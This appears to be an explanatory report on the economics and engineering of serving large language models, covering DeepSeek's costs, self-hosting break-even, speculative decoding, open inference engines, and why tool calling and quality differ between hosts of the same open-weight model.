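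One chip can't hold a model of this size along with 2,048 caches, so large services spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues describe the fastest arrangement as one expert per chip, with each chip processing about 32 tokens at a time. The network then limits the speed, because in every layer each token has to travel to nine experts (eight chosen and one that all tokens use) and the results have to come back. Over the 400-gigabit links DeepSeek used, this traffic alone takes nearly 15 ms per output token, which caps the speed at 67 tokens a second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 chips with much faster connections, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second, though Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is purely theoretical.

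A host may choose not to fill every expert. Erdil's full model, which includes network delays, estimates that a provider whose customers cared a lot about speed would run DeepSeek-V3 on 54 H100s, with 247 requests in progress at once. Each user would get 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million tokens. So a company with a few hundred requests in progress at all hours can run a competitive service for one large model, though not at the lowest possible cost.

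Hosts of open-weight models have a harder time getting that steady traffic, because several of them split the demand for the same model. Requests for a closed model all go to its developer and a few licensed clouds.

### DeepSeek's costs for one day

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of its post. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the machines would cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek calculated that charging R1's list prices for the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or 545% more than the cost.

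Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those prices and DeepSeek's caveats. R1 cost $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. V3 was much cheaper, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that DeepSeek called its actual revenue "substantially lower". The cost figure also covers only chip rent, leaving out staff, research and model training.

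The 545% figure depends on DeepSeek's prices, so the cost per token is a better measure of its engineering. DeepSeek said it took in 608 billion tokens that day, 56% of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion. The cost was about 11 cents per million tokens of input and output combined. Assigning the full cost to output gives 52 cents per million, which is still half of Erdil's estimate for a fast service. DeepSeek kept the cost low partly by serving each user slowly, at 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies that around 90,000 answers were in progress at any moment.

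DeepSeek also moved some machines to research and training at night, when demand fell below its daytime peak of 278 machines. Keeping all 278 on the service for 24 hours would have cost $106,752, or 23% more. A company that only hosts models has no training runs of its own to fill the night, though it can sell the spare hours at a discount for work that isn't urgent. These savings didn't depend on secret weights, since V3 and R1 were both open. Other hosts could run the same models but had less traffic to spread over their machines.

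### Racks and custom chips

Hosts and even single companies can rent rack-scale systems such as the NVL72, so the advantage goes to whoever can pay for them and keep them busy. The benefit also depends on software. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares a newer 72-chip rack with the older H200 by replaying real coding-agent sessions. Most of each request in these sessions comes from the cache, so the cost depends not only on chip speed but also on how much cache the system can keep, how fast the cache moves between machines and whether each request reaches a machine that holds the cache it needs.

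Newer chips may matter less than expected from their prices. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia hardware on Llama 3 70B and found that each generation raised the speed available at a given cost by only about 25%. The comparison ended with the H100 and used a dense model, which gains less from fast connections than a mixture-of-experts model does.

A chip that a provider designs for itself is harder for others to match. OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom announced one for inference, called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI said early tests showed performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". The companies disclosed few details (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*), so outsiders can't yet estimate the saving. OpenAI planned to install the chip from the end of 2026 with partners such as Microsoft, according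 to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). If the chip works as described and OpenAI keeps it for its own services, rival hosts couldn't get the same saving from published methods.

### When self-hosting pays

A company that buys its own hardware pays for it even when no one is using it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) calculates how long it takes before buying hardware becomes cheaper than using a commercial API. A 32-billion-parameter model on a $2,000 graphics card broke even within about two months against every service the paper listed. Kimi K2, which needed $240,000 of hardware, took nearly 9 months to break even against Claude 4 Opus, then one of the most expensive models, and 69 months against GPT-5.

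These estimates probably overstate the case for self-hosting. They leave out staff costs and assume that the hardware runs at full capacity throughout working hours. They also compare self-hosted open models with closed models from an API, although a company could rent an open model from a host instead. At the prices DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025, Pan and colleagues' formula gives a break-even time of 24 years for Kimi K2's hardware, even with free electricity.

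Small set-ups have the same problem with large models. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000 that runs the full DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. Running nonstop for three years, it would produce about 1.9 billion tokens, so the hardware alone would cost $5.28 per million tokens. DeepSeek sold R1, a model of the same size, for $2.19 per million.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports data from real work. Peng, a developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, spent 28 days working on a company codebase with Claude Code and Claude Opus through Anthropic's API. For the next 28 days, Peng used the open-source harness Opencode with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, running on four Nvidia chips in the company's own cluster. Peng, Lin and Lee priced the four chips at $16 an hour, and added the cost of upkeep and of the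 time spent fixing the agent's mistakes.

| Set-up | Computing cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through the API | $8,785 | $9,774 |
| GLM, charged for 160 hours of a shared machine | $2,560 | $5,859 |
| GLM, charged for all 672 hours | $10,752 | $14,051 |

Running GLM in-house was 40.1% cheaper than Claude if colleagues used the machine for the rest of the time, but 43.8% more expensive if it served only one developer. The break-even point was about 405 of the 672 hours in the four weeks. One developer uses only a small part of such a machine's capacity. GLM generated 5.06 million tokens over the period, which takes less than eight hours at the observed speed of about 185 tokens a second.

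Prefix caching substantially reduced the Claude bill. The agent sent the API about 760 tokens for every one it received, and 99.3% of the input came from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price. Without the cache, the same work would have cost $77,059. The company's own vLLM engine also cached prefixes and reused 86.4% of its input.

The study followed one person, who knew what it was testing, and the model, harness and hardware all changed at once. GLM did worse on quality. Repairs made up 74.9% of the changes Peng saved to the codebase with GLM and 45.9% with Claude, but the study can't show which part of the set-up was responsible. The study also notes that a discount of about 45% on Anthropic's list prices would wipe out the saving from sharing the machine.

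They did not price a third option, renting GLM from a host. At the list prices they quote, $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the GLM traffic would have cost about $1,283 without any discount for cached text. That is half the bill for the shared machine, before upkeep. On these figures, Pegatron's best reason to run GLM itself was to keep its code on its own network.

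Self-hosting can be far cheaper when one user has enough work to fill a batch. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026) tested database queries that ask a model about each row, such as whether a film review is positive. A small Gemma model on a single 16 GB graphics card ran the whole benchmark for $0.58, while other systems using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $226.64 on average. The Gemma model did at least as well as closed models 57% of the time, though it fell behind on images and audio. Some of the saving came from Glenn's software, which removes duplicate rows and applies ordinary filters before it calls the model. But a table with thousands of rows also gives the chip many requests to run at once, just as thousands of customers do for a hosted service.

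## How open inference software catches up with private systems

Many companies that host open-weight models build on vLLM or SGLang instead of writing their own inference engine. A private serving technique can reach them only after its inventor publishes it and someone adds it to these engines. Adding DeepSeek's recent techniques has taken days or weeks. Publication can take much longer because the company that invented a technique may prefer to keep it private.

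### From PagedAttention to DeepSeek's components

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues there described PagedAttention, the method by which vLLM allocates cache memory in small blocks. Much as an operating system does for each program, the engine keeps a table for each request, listing the blocks that hold its cache. Two requests that begin with the same text can therefore share blocks.

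SGLang followed in early 2024, built by some of the same researchers. It keeps the caches of finished requests in a tree organized by their text, so it can find the longest opening that a new request shares with an earlier one. vLLM added its own automatic prefix caching that year. Both teams have since founded companies, Inferact for vLLM and RadixArk for SGLang, and each has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026).

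DeepSeek uses a private engine but started publishing parts of it in February 2025. FlashMLA computes attention, the step in which a model looks up earlier text, directly on DeepSeek's compressed KV cache. DeepEP sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and returns the results. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of low-precision numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a large model. DeepSeek's *open infra index* also lists a tool that balances work between experts and 3FS, a file system that can read stored caches at over 40 GiB a second per machine.

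Open engines can call these components directly, so their developers don't have to rewrite them. SGLang uses FlashMLA for DeepSeek V4, and vLLM has taken a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on the chip) from DeepGEMM. DeepEP's second version was on vLLM's to-do list in June 2026.

With V4, DeepSeek released another kernel, MegaMoE, for mixture-of-experts layers. Chips running these layers often wait for tokens to arrive from other chips. MegaMoE divides the experts into groups and computes one group while the tokens for the next are still travelling. DeepSeek gives a theoretical speedup of 1.92 times over a simple version. Shan and colleagues point out that this means the simple version spends almost half its time on communication.

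In 2025, DeepSeek did not release the whole of its engine, one of the best-known private serving systems. It explained in April that the engine was an early fork of the open-source vLLM (a copy developed separately) and depended heavily on DeepSeek's internal tools for managing its machines. It also said that a small research team could not maintain a large open-source project, as Riley (2026) recounts in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*.

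### DeepSeek V4 in its first 43 days

A model can run slowly on some chips even after it and its kernels are published. SemiAnalysis maintains InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures how fast public software runs a model on different chips. Shan and colleagues used it to track how fast DeepSeek V4 Pro ran from its release in late April 2026 until early June.

The headline result is a hundredfold improvement in 26 days, although the chart behind it runs from a build of 25 April to one of 27 May, which is 32 days. The result applies to one chip, AMD's MI355X, running SGLang, and the starting point was barely usable. On the first day, the chip gave each user one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. V4 Pro stores its experts' weights in 4 bits, but at first only an 8-bit version worked on AMD's software, and many operations fell back on slow, generic code. AMD's engineers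 replaced that code with optimized kernels and got the 4-bit version running. Their first round of fixes produced the biggest percentage gain.

Nvidia's chips improved much less because vLLM and SGLang already ran V4 well on them on release day.

| Chip and engine | Main changes | Gain | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | Proper kernels in place of generic code, 4-bit experts | Over 100 times | 32 days |
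| Nvidia B300, SGLang | MegaMoE, experts spread over four chips instead of eight | 3 times | Under a week |
| Nvidia B200, vLLM | MegaMoE and similar kernels, wider spreading of experts, better scheduling | About 1.7 times | Release to 5 June |

The B200 figure measures tokens per unit of electrical power when each user gets 50 tokens a second. The two Nvidia gains fit Modal's estimate that engines have room to become two or three times faster without changes to the underlying algorithms. They are probably a better guide than the AMD figure to what a host gains by waiting a few weeks after a release.

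The chipmakers' own engines did worse at first. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM had code that relied on one of the model's internal dimensions being 4,096, but in V4 Pro it is 7,168. A check rejected the larger size, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the underlying code. For more than a week, until SemiAnalysis wrote a fix, the default settings corrupted the model's calculations without causing a crash. AMD's engine, ATOM, could initially serve only one user at a time. Both engines later improved, and by June TensorRT-LLM outperformed the community engines in some conditions.

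InferenceX compares public software with earlier public software. It has no measurements of DeepSeek's private engine, so it can't show how far ahead DeepSeek was while the open engines were catching up.

### Open engines in the provider rankings

Artificial Analysis measures how fast different hosts serve the same model. In May 2026, the cloud company DigitalOcean led its charts for three open-weight models, running all of them on vLLM. It ranked first among 12 providers for Qwen 3.5 397B. For DeepSeek V3.2, it reached 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times what most providers reported. This account comes from vLLM's own team, which helped build the deployments.

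Much of the work was merging kernels. Each layer of DeepSeek V3.2 launched about 33 kernels, many of which finished in microseconds but took a fixed time to launch. The team aimed to cut this to about ten. On four chips, with a single user and no speculative decoding, the merged kernels raised the speed from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens a second.

Qwen 3.5 needed different changes. vLLM can merge some operations automatically, but it did not recognise Qwen's unusual version of one of them. About half of decode time went on exchanges between chips that vLLM would normally have combined with other work. Small differences in a model's design can therefore slow an engine until someone writes code for that model, which is one reason new models take weeks to reach full speed.

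The team says the improvements are in the public version of vLLM or on their way there, so other hosts can use them. Its broader conclusion, that the fastest inference is now open source, is harder to support. The rankings cover hosts of the same open weights and leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also measure whole services, so a host may lead because it has newer chips or fewer users per chip. Output speed for one user is also a weak indicator of cost, since a host can usually raise it by running smaller batches.

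### How DSpark spread

DSpark, DeepSeek's 2026 method for speculative decoding, is a good test of how quickly open inference software copies private systems because the date DeepSeek started using it is known. Before DSpark, DeepSeek's service guessed only one token ahead. Longer guesses helped when traffic was light, but when it was heavy, the rejected tokens took up capacity other users needed.

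*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes. The first makes a draft model's longer guesses more accurate. When the model predicts several tokens in one pass, it chooses each without knowing the others, so it can mix "of course" with "no problem" and produce "of problem". DSpark still does most of the computation in one pass, then adjusts each token to fit the one before it.

The second change is to check only the guesses that are likely to be worth it. DSpark estimates the chance that the large model will accept each guess, assuming that it accepted the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that a guess survives. In an invented example, one user is waiting for code and another for a poem:

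| Request | First guess survives | Second guess survives | Third guess survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| Poem | 60% | 30% | 15% |

If the machine has room to check four guesses, checking two for the code and two for the poem yields an average of 2.7 accepted tokens. DSpark would check all three guesses for the code and one for the poem, which yields an average of 3.2. Each request also gets one token from the large model, so the total rises from 4.7 to 5.2 tokens per step, an increase of about 10%.

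DSpark also chooses how many guesses to check in total. For each possible number, it multiplies the expected tokens per step by the steps per second the machine can run, then picks the number with the highest product. When the machine is lightly loaded, extra checks barely slow each step, so DSpark checks more guesses.

On DeepSeek's live traffic, DSpark gave each V4-Flash user 60% to 85% more tokens a second than the old system at the same total output, and each V4-Pro user 57% to 78% more. Cheng and colleagues also report that total output rose by 661% when every V4-Flash user had to get at least 120 tokens a second. They caution that this is not a typical speedup, because the old system could serve very few users at that speed.

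| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early May | DeepSeek puts DSpark into production, two weeks after V4's release |
| 27 June | DeepSeek publishes the method, the draft models and training code |
| 6 July | SGLang supports DSpark |
| 28 July | vLLM's developers announce support for its draft models |
| 14 August | vLLM announces that it can vary the number of guesses it checks |

SGLang had DSpark about two months after DeepSeek started using it and nine days after DeepSeek published it. vLLM reproduced the full method a little over three months after DeepSeek's first use. Paid engineers did much of this work. Marques, Flynn and colleagues (2026), who announced the July release in *Parallel All the Way Down*, work at Red Hat, and engineers from Red Hat and Nvidia built the August release.

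The copies are close but not identical. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) reports the same pattern of gains as DeepSeek's paper, but with different numbers because the hardware and traffic were different. In a test with mixed requests, SGLang checked an average of 5.24 tokens at a time for school mathematics problems and 2.91 for poetry. SGLang's scheduler was a first version that LMSYS expected to improve. At launch, the variable checking that vLLM (2026) describes worked only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and could not run alongside LoRA add-ons.

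Each model also needs its own draft model. DeepSeek's two DSpark releases were existing V4 models with a drafting module added, as 李 (2026) explained in *梁文锋署名论文，DeepSeek首轮融资后大动作*. Novita AI's *Scaling Kimi Inference with DSpark Speculative Decoding in vLLM* has since described DSpark draft models for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 Code. KDnuggets' *Speed Up LLM Inference with DSpark Speculative Decoding* found a 1.31x speedup in llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, but few models had a compatible draft model.

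Researchers have also built on DeepSeek's work. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) has the draft model propose several branching continuations, which raised V4-Flash's decode throughput by up to 18.5% compared with proposing a single continuation. The method can be combined with DSpark.

### DeepInfer

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the engine behind its own service. Eighteen months earlier, it had explained why it would not release its engine. DeepSeek says one cluster running DeepInfer handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times what its whole service handled on the day in early 2025 for which it published figures.

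DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip machines and decode on groups of 64 to 128 chips with fast connections, according to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*. Decode needs the larger groups to spread the experts over many chips. DeepSeek adds or removes machines in each group as traffic changes.

DeepInfer's scheduler tries to keep the AI chips from sitting idle between steps. As kernels get faster, the time the CPU takes to organise the next batch becomes a larger share of the total, so DeepInfer prepares the next step while the current one is still running. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, which examines the code, explains why this is difficult with speculative decoding. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens in its cache and three guessed tokens are being checked, the length of the text is still unknown when the next step begins. DeepInfer reserves enough memory for all the guesses,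 and the AI chip corrects the length after the model has accepted or rejected them. The open engine SGLang already had a scheduler of this general kind.

The caches are harder to reproduce. DeepSeek keeps the main cache for three days for agents and seven days for chatbot conversations, in about 100 PiB of storage managed by 3FS. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, this holds roughly 127 trillion tokens, less than one day's traffic. If the storage serves only the one cluster and holds a single copy of everything, three days of text fits only if about three-quarters of the tokens are repeats. That is plausible for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. The smaller cache of recent text lasts about 180 seconds and is still available for over 98% of the requests that need it.

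DeepInfer includes DSpark, but DeepSeek's figures for it look much smaller than those in the paper. Riley reports that choosing which of five guesses to check cuts the number of checks by about 30% and raises throughput by an estimated 4% to 7%. 卜 reports a measured gain of 6%. These figures compare variable checking with checking all five guesses every time, whereas the paper's 60% to 85% compares all of DSpark with the old system of one guess. Most of DSpark's benefit at DeepSeek therefore seems to come from better and longer guesses. A likely reason, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that DeepSeek's decode machines usually have arithmetic capacity to spare, so checking a few bad guesses adds little time.

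#### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek did not publish its KV cache manager, the software that coordinates separate prefill and decode machines, or the load balancer that distributes requests between copies of the model. It says the cache and load-balancing code depend too closely on its internal infrastructure to release, though it described both in a blog post. DeepInfer does include code for balancing work between experts. 刘 (2026), in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*, concludes that companies will have to build or integrate the missing pieces before they can run a complete online service.

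Some of these private systems have open alternatives. DeepSeek published its 3FS file system in 2025, and on V4's release day vLLM could already run prefill and decode on separate Nvidia machines. But a host that combines these components has to tune them to work together, and DeepSeek has done that tuning with far more traffic than most hosts will see.

DeepInfer also supports only one model, V4.1-Flash, and two families of chips, Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950. It does not support Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200. The smallest set-up that DeepSeek considers efficient has 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode. A company with eight chips and several models to serve would do better with vLLM or SGLang, although both projects can reuse code from DeepInfer.

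DeepSeek has promised to publish the inference code for its future models in DeepInfer as well, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). If it publishes the code when it releases each model, other hosts will no longer have to wait seven weeks for a technique like DSpark. DeepSeek also released deepseek-recipe, a component that helps other hosts match the behaviour of its official API.

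### Why $38 an hour is not profit

DeepSeek also said that its cluster brings in $38 per GPU per hour at off-peak prices, or over $330,000 a year. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* explains that DeepSeek calculated this theoretical figure by multiplying the tokens it processed by its public API prices. DeepSeek did not say what share of those tokens customers paid for.

The number of chips is also unknown. Each chip would bring in $912 a day. At an average price of one cent per million tokens, 155 trillion tokens would be worth $1.55 million, which implies about 1,700 chips. A price of five cents would imply about 8,500 chips. Without the average price or the number of chips, outsiders can't work out how many tokens each chip produces.

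The closest comparison is with DeepSeek's figures for one day in early 2025. At R1's list prices, that day's theoretical revenue works out at about $13 per chip per hour. The new figure is almost three times as high, but the model, the prices and probably the chips have changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much the software has improved.

Profit depends on costs that DeepSeek didn't disclose. 腾讯科技 gives an example that assumes a chip costs $10 an hour to run, including everything from electricity to staff. The host would break even if it earned 26% of the theoretical $38 an hour. If it earned half, it would keep $9 an hour. The example simplifies by treating income as proportional to use.

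Real computing companies can have high revenue and still lose money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but had a net loss of $626 million. Its expenses included $1.39 billion in depreciation and amortisation, mostly the falling value of its equipment, and $640 million in net interest on its debts. Competition can also reduce the $38. If DeepInfer helps other hosts serve V4.1-Flash cheaply, they can lower their prices, and DeepSeek may have to do the same.

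### What outsiders can learn about closed providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published nothing comparable about how they serve their best models. Outsiders can see a service's prices and measure its response time and failure rate. They can also learn something from the software around the model, such as Codex's public code.

The financial figures are less informative about engineering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8 billion on computing for inference in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2024, and that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and that Anthropic expected about 40% for 2025. Both were below the companies' own forecasts, partly because inference cost more than expected. But margins also depend on prices, free users and how much subscribers use a service for a fixed monthly fee,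 so OpenAI's margin could have fallen even while its software was improving.

A closed service's speed and price are hard to interpret because the size of its model is secret. A service that produces 100 tokens a second might be running a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on very efficient software, or one that uses 20 billion on software half as efficient. With DeepSeek's models, outsiders know the number of parameters and the size of the cache, and they can run the same weights on vLLM to compare. Gemini is even harder to compare than other closed models because Google runs it on chips of its own design, so Nvidia benchmarks are little help in estimating its costs.

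The same problem applies to The Information's report that OpenAI had found a way to halve its inference costs. The saving may have come from methods that no public engine has, or from methods that vLLM and SGLang already used. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI described the changes or somebody ran the same model on both systems. But OpenAI's engineers can read all the code in vLLM, SGLang and DeepInfer, and their company is one of InferenceX's supporters.

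## Why the same open-weight model differs between hosts

A host may run DeepSeek's weights as fast as DeepSeek does and still give worse answers. The weights determine only the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. The host's software assembles that text, picks a token and converts the output into a format a harness can use. A mistake in this software looks to a customer like a weaker model, and on a benchmark it can exaggerate an open model's lag.

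### Precision, sampling and context

Some hosts store a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but rounds the weights. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.30 would become 0.333, whereas 8 bits would give 0.302. (Real formats use better-chosen values.) Artificial Analysis labels some hosts of Kimi K2.6 by precision, such as DeepInfra at 4 bits and GMI at 8. Quality is at risk when a host rounds further than the developer did, but a low bit count alone doesn't prove that quality has fallen, since DeepSeek itself released V4 Pro with its experts in 4 bits.

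Short tests can easily miss errors caused by rounding. If rounding spoiled one token in 10,000, about 95% of 500-token answers would contain no spoiled token, but only 5% of 30,000-token answers would. Models often recover from a bad token, so the real damage would be smaller than these figures suggest.

Hosts also choose default settings for picking tokens, the main one being temperature. At 1.0 the engine uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. For example, a temperature of 0.6 changes probabilities of 70% and 30% to about 80% and 20%. Moonshot AI tests one version of Kimi K2 at 0.6 and another, K2 Thinking, at 1.0, so a host that applies one default to both will run at least one of them at the wrong temperature. Users often reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to Moonshot, and the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces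 a significant portion of these cases to wrong settings.

Moonshot's API now enforces the right settings in thinking mode and checks that the customer's software sends back the model's earlier reasoning. Without that text, the next prompt contains the model's past actions but not the reasons for them.

The context limit, the most text a model can process at once, also varies between hosts. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3 with a limit of one million tokens at Amazon Bedrock, Baseten and DigitalOcean, but 205,000 at Databricks. A conversation of 150,000 tokens fits at all four, but one of 300,000 won't fit at Databricks unless the harness shortens it.

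### One tool call, from tokens to structured output

A harness needs a tool call as structured data, with the tool's name and its arguments in separate fields. The model reads and produces only tokens, so the host's software has to convert the harness's requests into tokens and the model's output back into structured data. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 0905, a version from September 2025, on vLLM and sent it Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests. The model made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API.

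When a user asks for tomorrow's trains to Lyon in a harness with a "search" tool, the API receives a list of messages and a definition of the tool. A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, joins these into one text and marks who wrote each part. The last marker should open the assistant's turn, but vLLM left it out when running Kimi. For security, vLLM passed on only options that the model's formatting code declared by name, and Kimi's code accepted the option that adds this marker through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it. The prompt therefore ended with the user's question, and the model often continued the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool.

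Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message with a tool call often has no other text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list with one empty entry, and the template, which expected plain text, printed the code for that list into the prompt.

To call a tool, the model, given a correct prompt, outputs a marker, an ID such as "functions.search:2", another marker and the arguments. vLLM's parser extracted the tool's name by splitting the ID at the dot and the colon. But the model sometimes produced "search:2", copying the format of IDs that another system had left in the conversation. The parser failed because this ID had no dot, and vLLM discarded a usable call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old IDs before they reach the model.

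After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007, but 318 still failed. In some of these, the model called a tool that wasn't in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot was helping to add one.

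Each model family needs its own version of this code. DeepSeek V3.2 puts its tool calls in tags, somewhat like a web page's, and leaves out the quotation marks around strings, as vLLM's *deepseek_v32_encoding* shows. Each value has a label showing whether it is a string. A parser that ignored the label could turn the postcode 02139 into the number 2139. DeepSeek published a reference parser for V4, but warns in the documentation (copied on the model-sharing site Hugging Face) that it doesn't repair malformed output, and recommends more error handling for production use.

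### Moonshot's scores for other hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to other hosts and compares their responses with those of Moonshot's own API. One measure is the share of a host's tool calls that have a valid format. The other is whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot:

similarity = 2 × requests on which both call a tool / (Moonshot's calls + the host's calls)

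Output is partly random, so even Moonshot's API doesn't score 100% when Moonshot runs it again. It averages 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% and 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host or engine | K2 Thinking, valid calls | K2 0905, valid calls | Similarity below Moonshot's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% | |
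| Fireworks | 100% | 100% | |
| SiliconFlow | 98.96% | 99.77% | |
| Novita AI | 96.46% | 100% | K2 Thinking (72.22%) |
| SGLang | 95.52% | 73.13% | |
| vLLM | 87.22% | 76.00% | |
| DeepInfra | 86.91% | 100% | |
| Together | 84.63% | 71.96% | |
| Chutes | 83.05% | 96.70% | K2 Thinking (68.10%) |
| Groq | Not listed | 100% | K2 0905 (69.52%) |
| Nebius | Not listed | 84.47% | K2 0905 (50.60%) |

A host's good score on one model is weak evidence of how it will score on another, as DeepInfra's two results show. Groq's calls all had a valid format, but Groq often called tools on different requests than Moonshot did. For K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot did so on 1,958. Chutes's similarity score implies that Moonshot also called a tool on about 1,910 of those 3,657 requests, but not on the other 1,750 or so.

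On K2 0905, Together and three other hosts scored between 71% and 73% for valid calls, close to the open engines' own results. These hosts may have been running those engines without anything like the Enforcer.

Small differences in error rate add up when an agent makes many calls. If failures were independent, an agent would get through ten calls without an invalid one 90% of the time at SiliconFlow's rate for K2 Thinking, but only 25% of the time at vLLM's. A harness can retry a failed call, but retrying takes more time and tokens.

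Moonshot competes with these hosts and treats its own API's behaviour as correct. But it has published half the requests, so others can check its results, and the open toolkit behind EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* includes a version of the test. The scores are more than a year old, and many hosts have probably fixed their faults since.

Moonshot AI released a broader test with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. It first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs image tasks, tool calls and mathematics problems with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, long enough to reveal rounding and cache faults. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and works directly on fixes in vLLM and SGLang, so that each host doesn't have to find the same bug.

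### Speed, price and errors across 29 hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies hosts using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between them. The data cover October to December 2025, when AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. About 89% of the requests came from within China.

For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5% of the developer's. Speeds varied much more, and the developers' own services were not always the fastest. On about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, AI Ping's routing produced around 90% more tokens a second than DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek had earlier kept its costs down by serving each user slowly, which makes this gap less surprising. Routing could also save money on some models. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan through AI Ping, compared with 7,355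 yuan at the official price.

Some hosts handled over a million calls with fewer than 0.3% of responses counted as slow, while the share was nearly 5% at others with less traffic. If slow responses were independent, an agent making 100 calls would get at least one 26% of the time at a 0.3% rate and over 99% of the time at a 5% rate. Li and colleagues don't disclose the response time that counted as slow. They also report response time and context length only in broad categories, so outsiders can't calculate how much hosts differed on either.

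Many hosts also reported errors incorrectly. Web servers return a status code with each response, and 200 means success. Some hosts returned 200 with an empty response after a failure, so a harness couldn't tell the failure from an empty answer. Others returned 400, the code for a mistake by the customer, when their own server had failed. A harness that relies on this code may not retry a request that would have worked the second time.

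In a separate test of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 hosts offered each model in OpenAI's API format, but only 3.6 offered it in Anthropic's. A developer whose agent uses Anthropic's format must either choose from far fewer hosts or convert the requests.

AI Ping benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, and Li and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest. They didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, so a faster host may have been running rounded weights. This matters because 77.1% of the default routing settings on AI Ping favoured speed, and a customer who routes by speed alone won't notice the faults that Moonshot's test checks for.

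### The features that agents expect from an API

Mozilla.ai makes an agent product called Octonous, which can run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of its developers, in *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*, describes what breaks when such an agent switches to an open model behind an "OpenAI-compatible" API. Basic chat works on the first try. Then the missing features start to show:

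- **Web search.** Anthropic's servers run searches for the agent and return the sources. An endpoint with no search leaves the model to answer from old training data.
- **Files and code execution.** The API needs somewhere to store an uploaded file and an isolated machine on which to run code. A request to analyse a spreadsheet fails twice if the host offers neither.
- **Prompt caching.** Octonous controls which parts of a prompt Anthropic caches. With an open engine, it has to accept whatever automatic caching the host provides, if any.
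- **Token accounting.** If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, a bare report of 100,000 input tokens could mean the full price, a tenth of it or anything in between.

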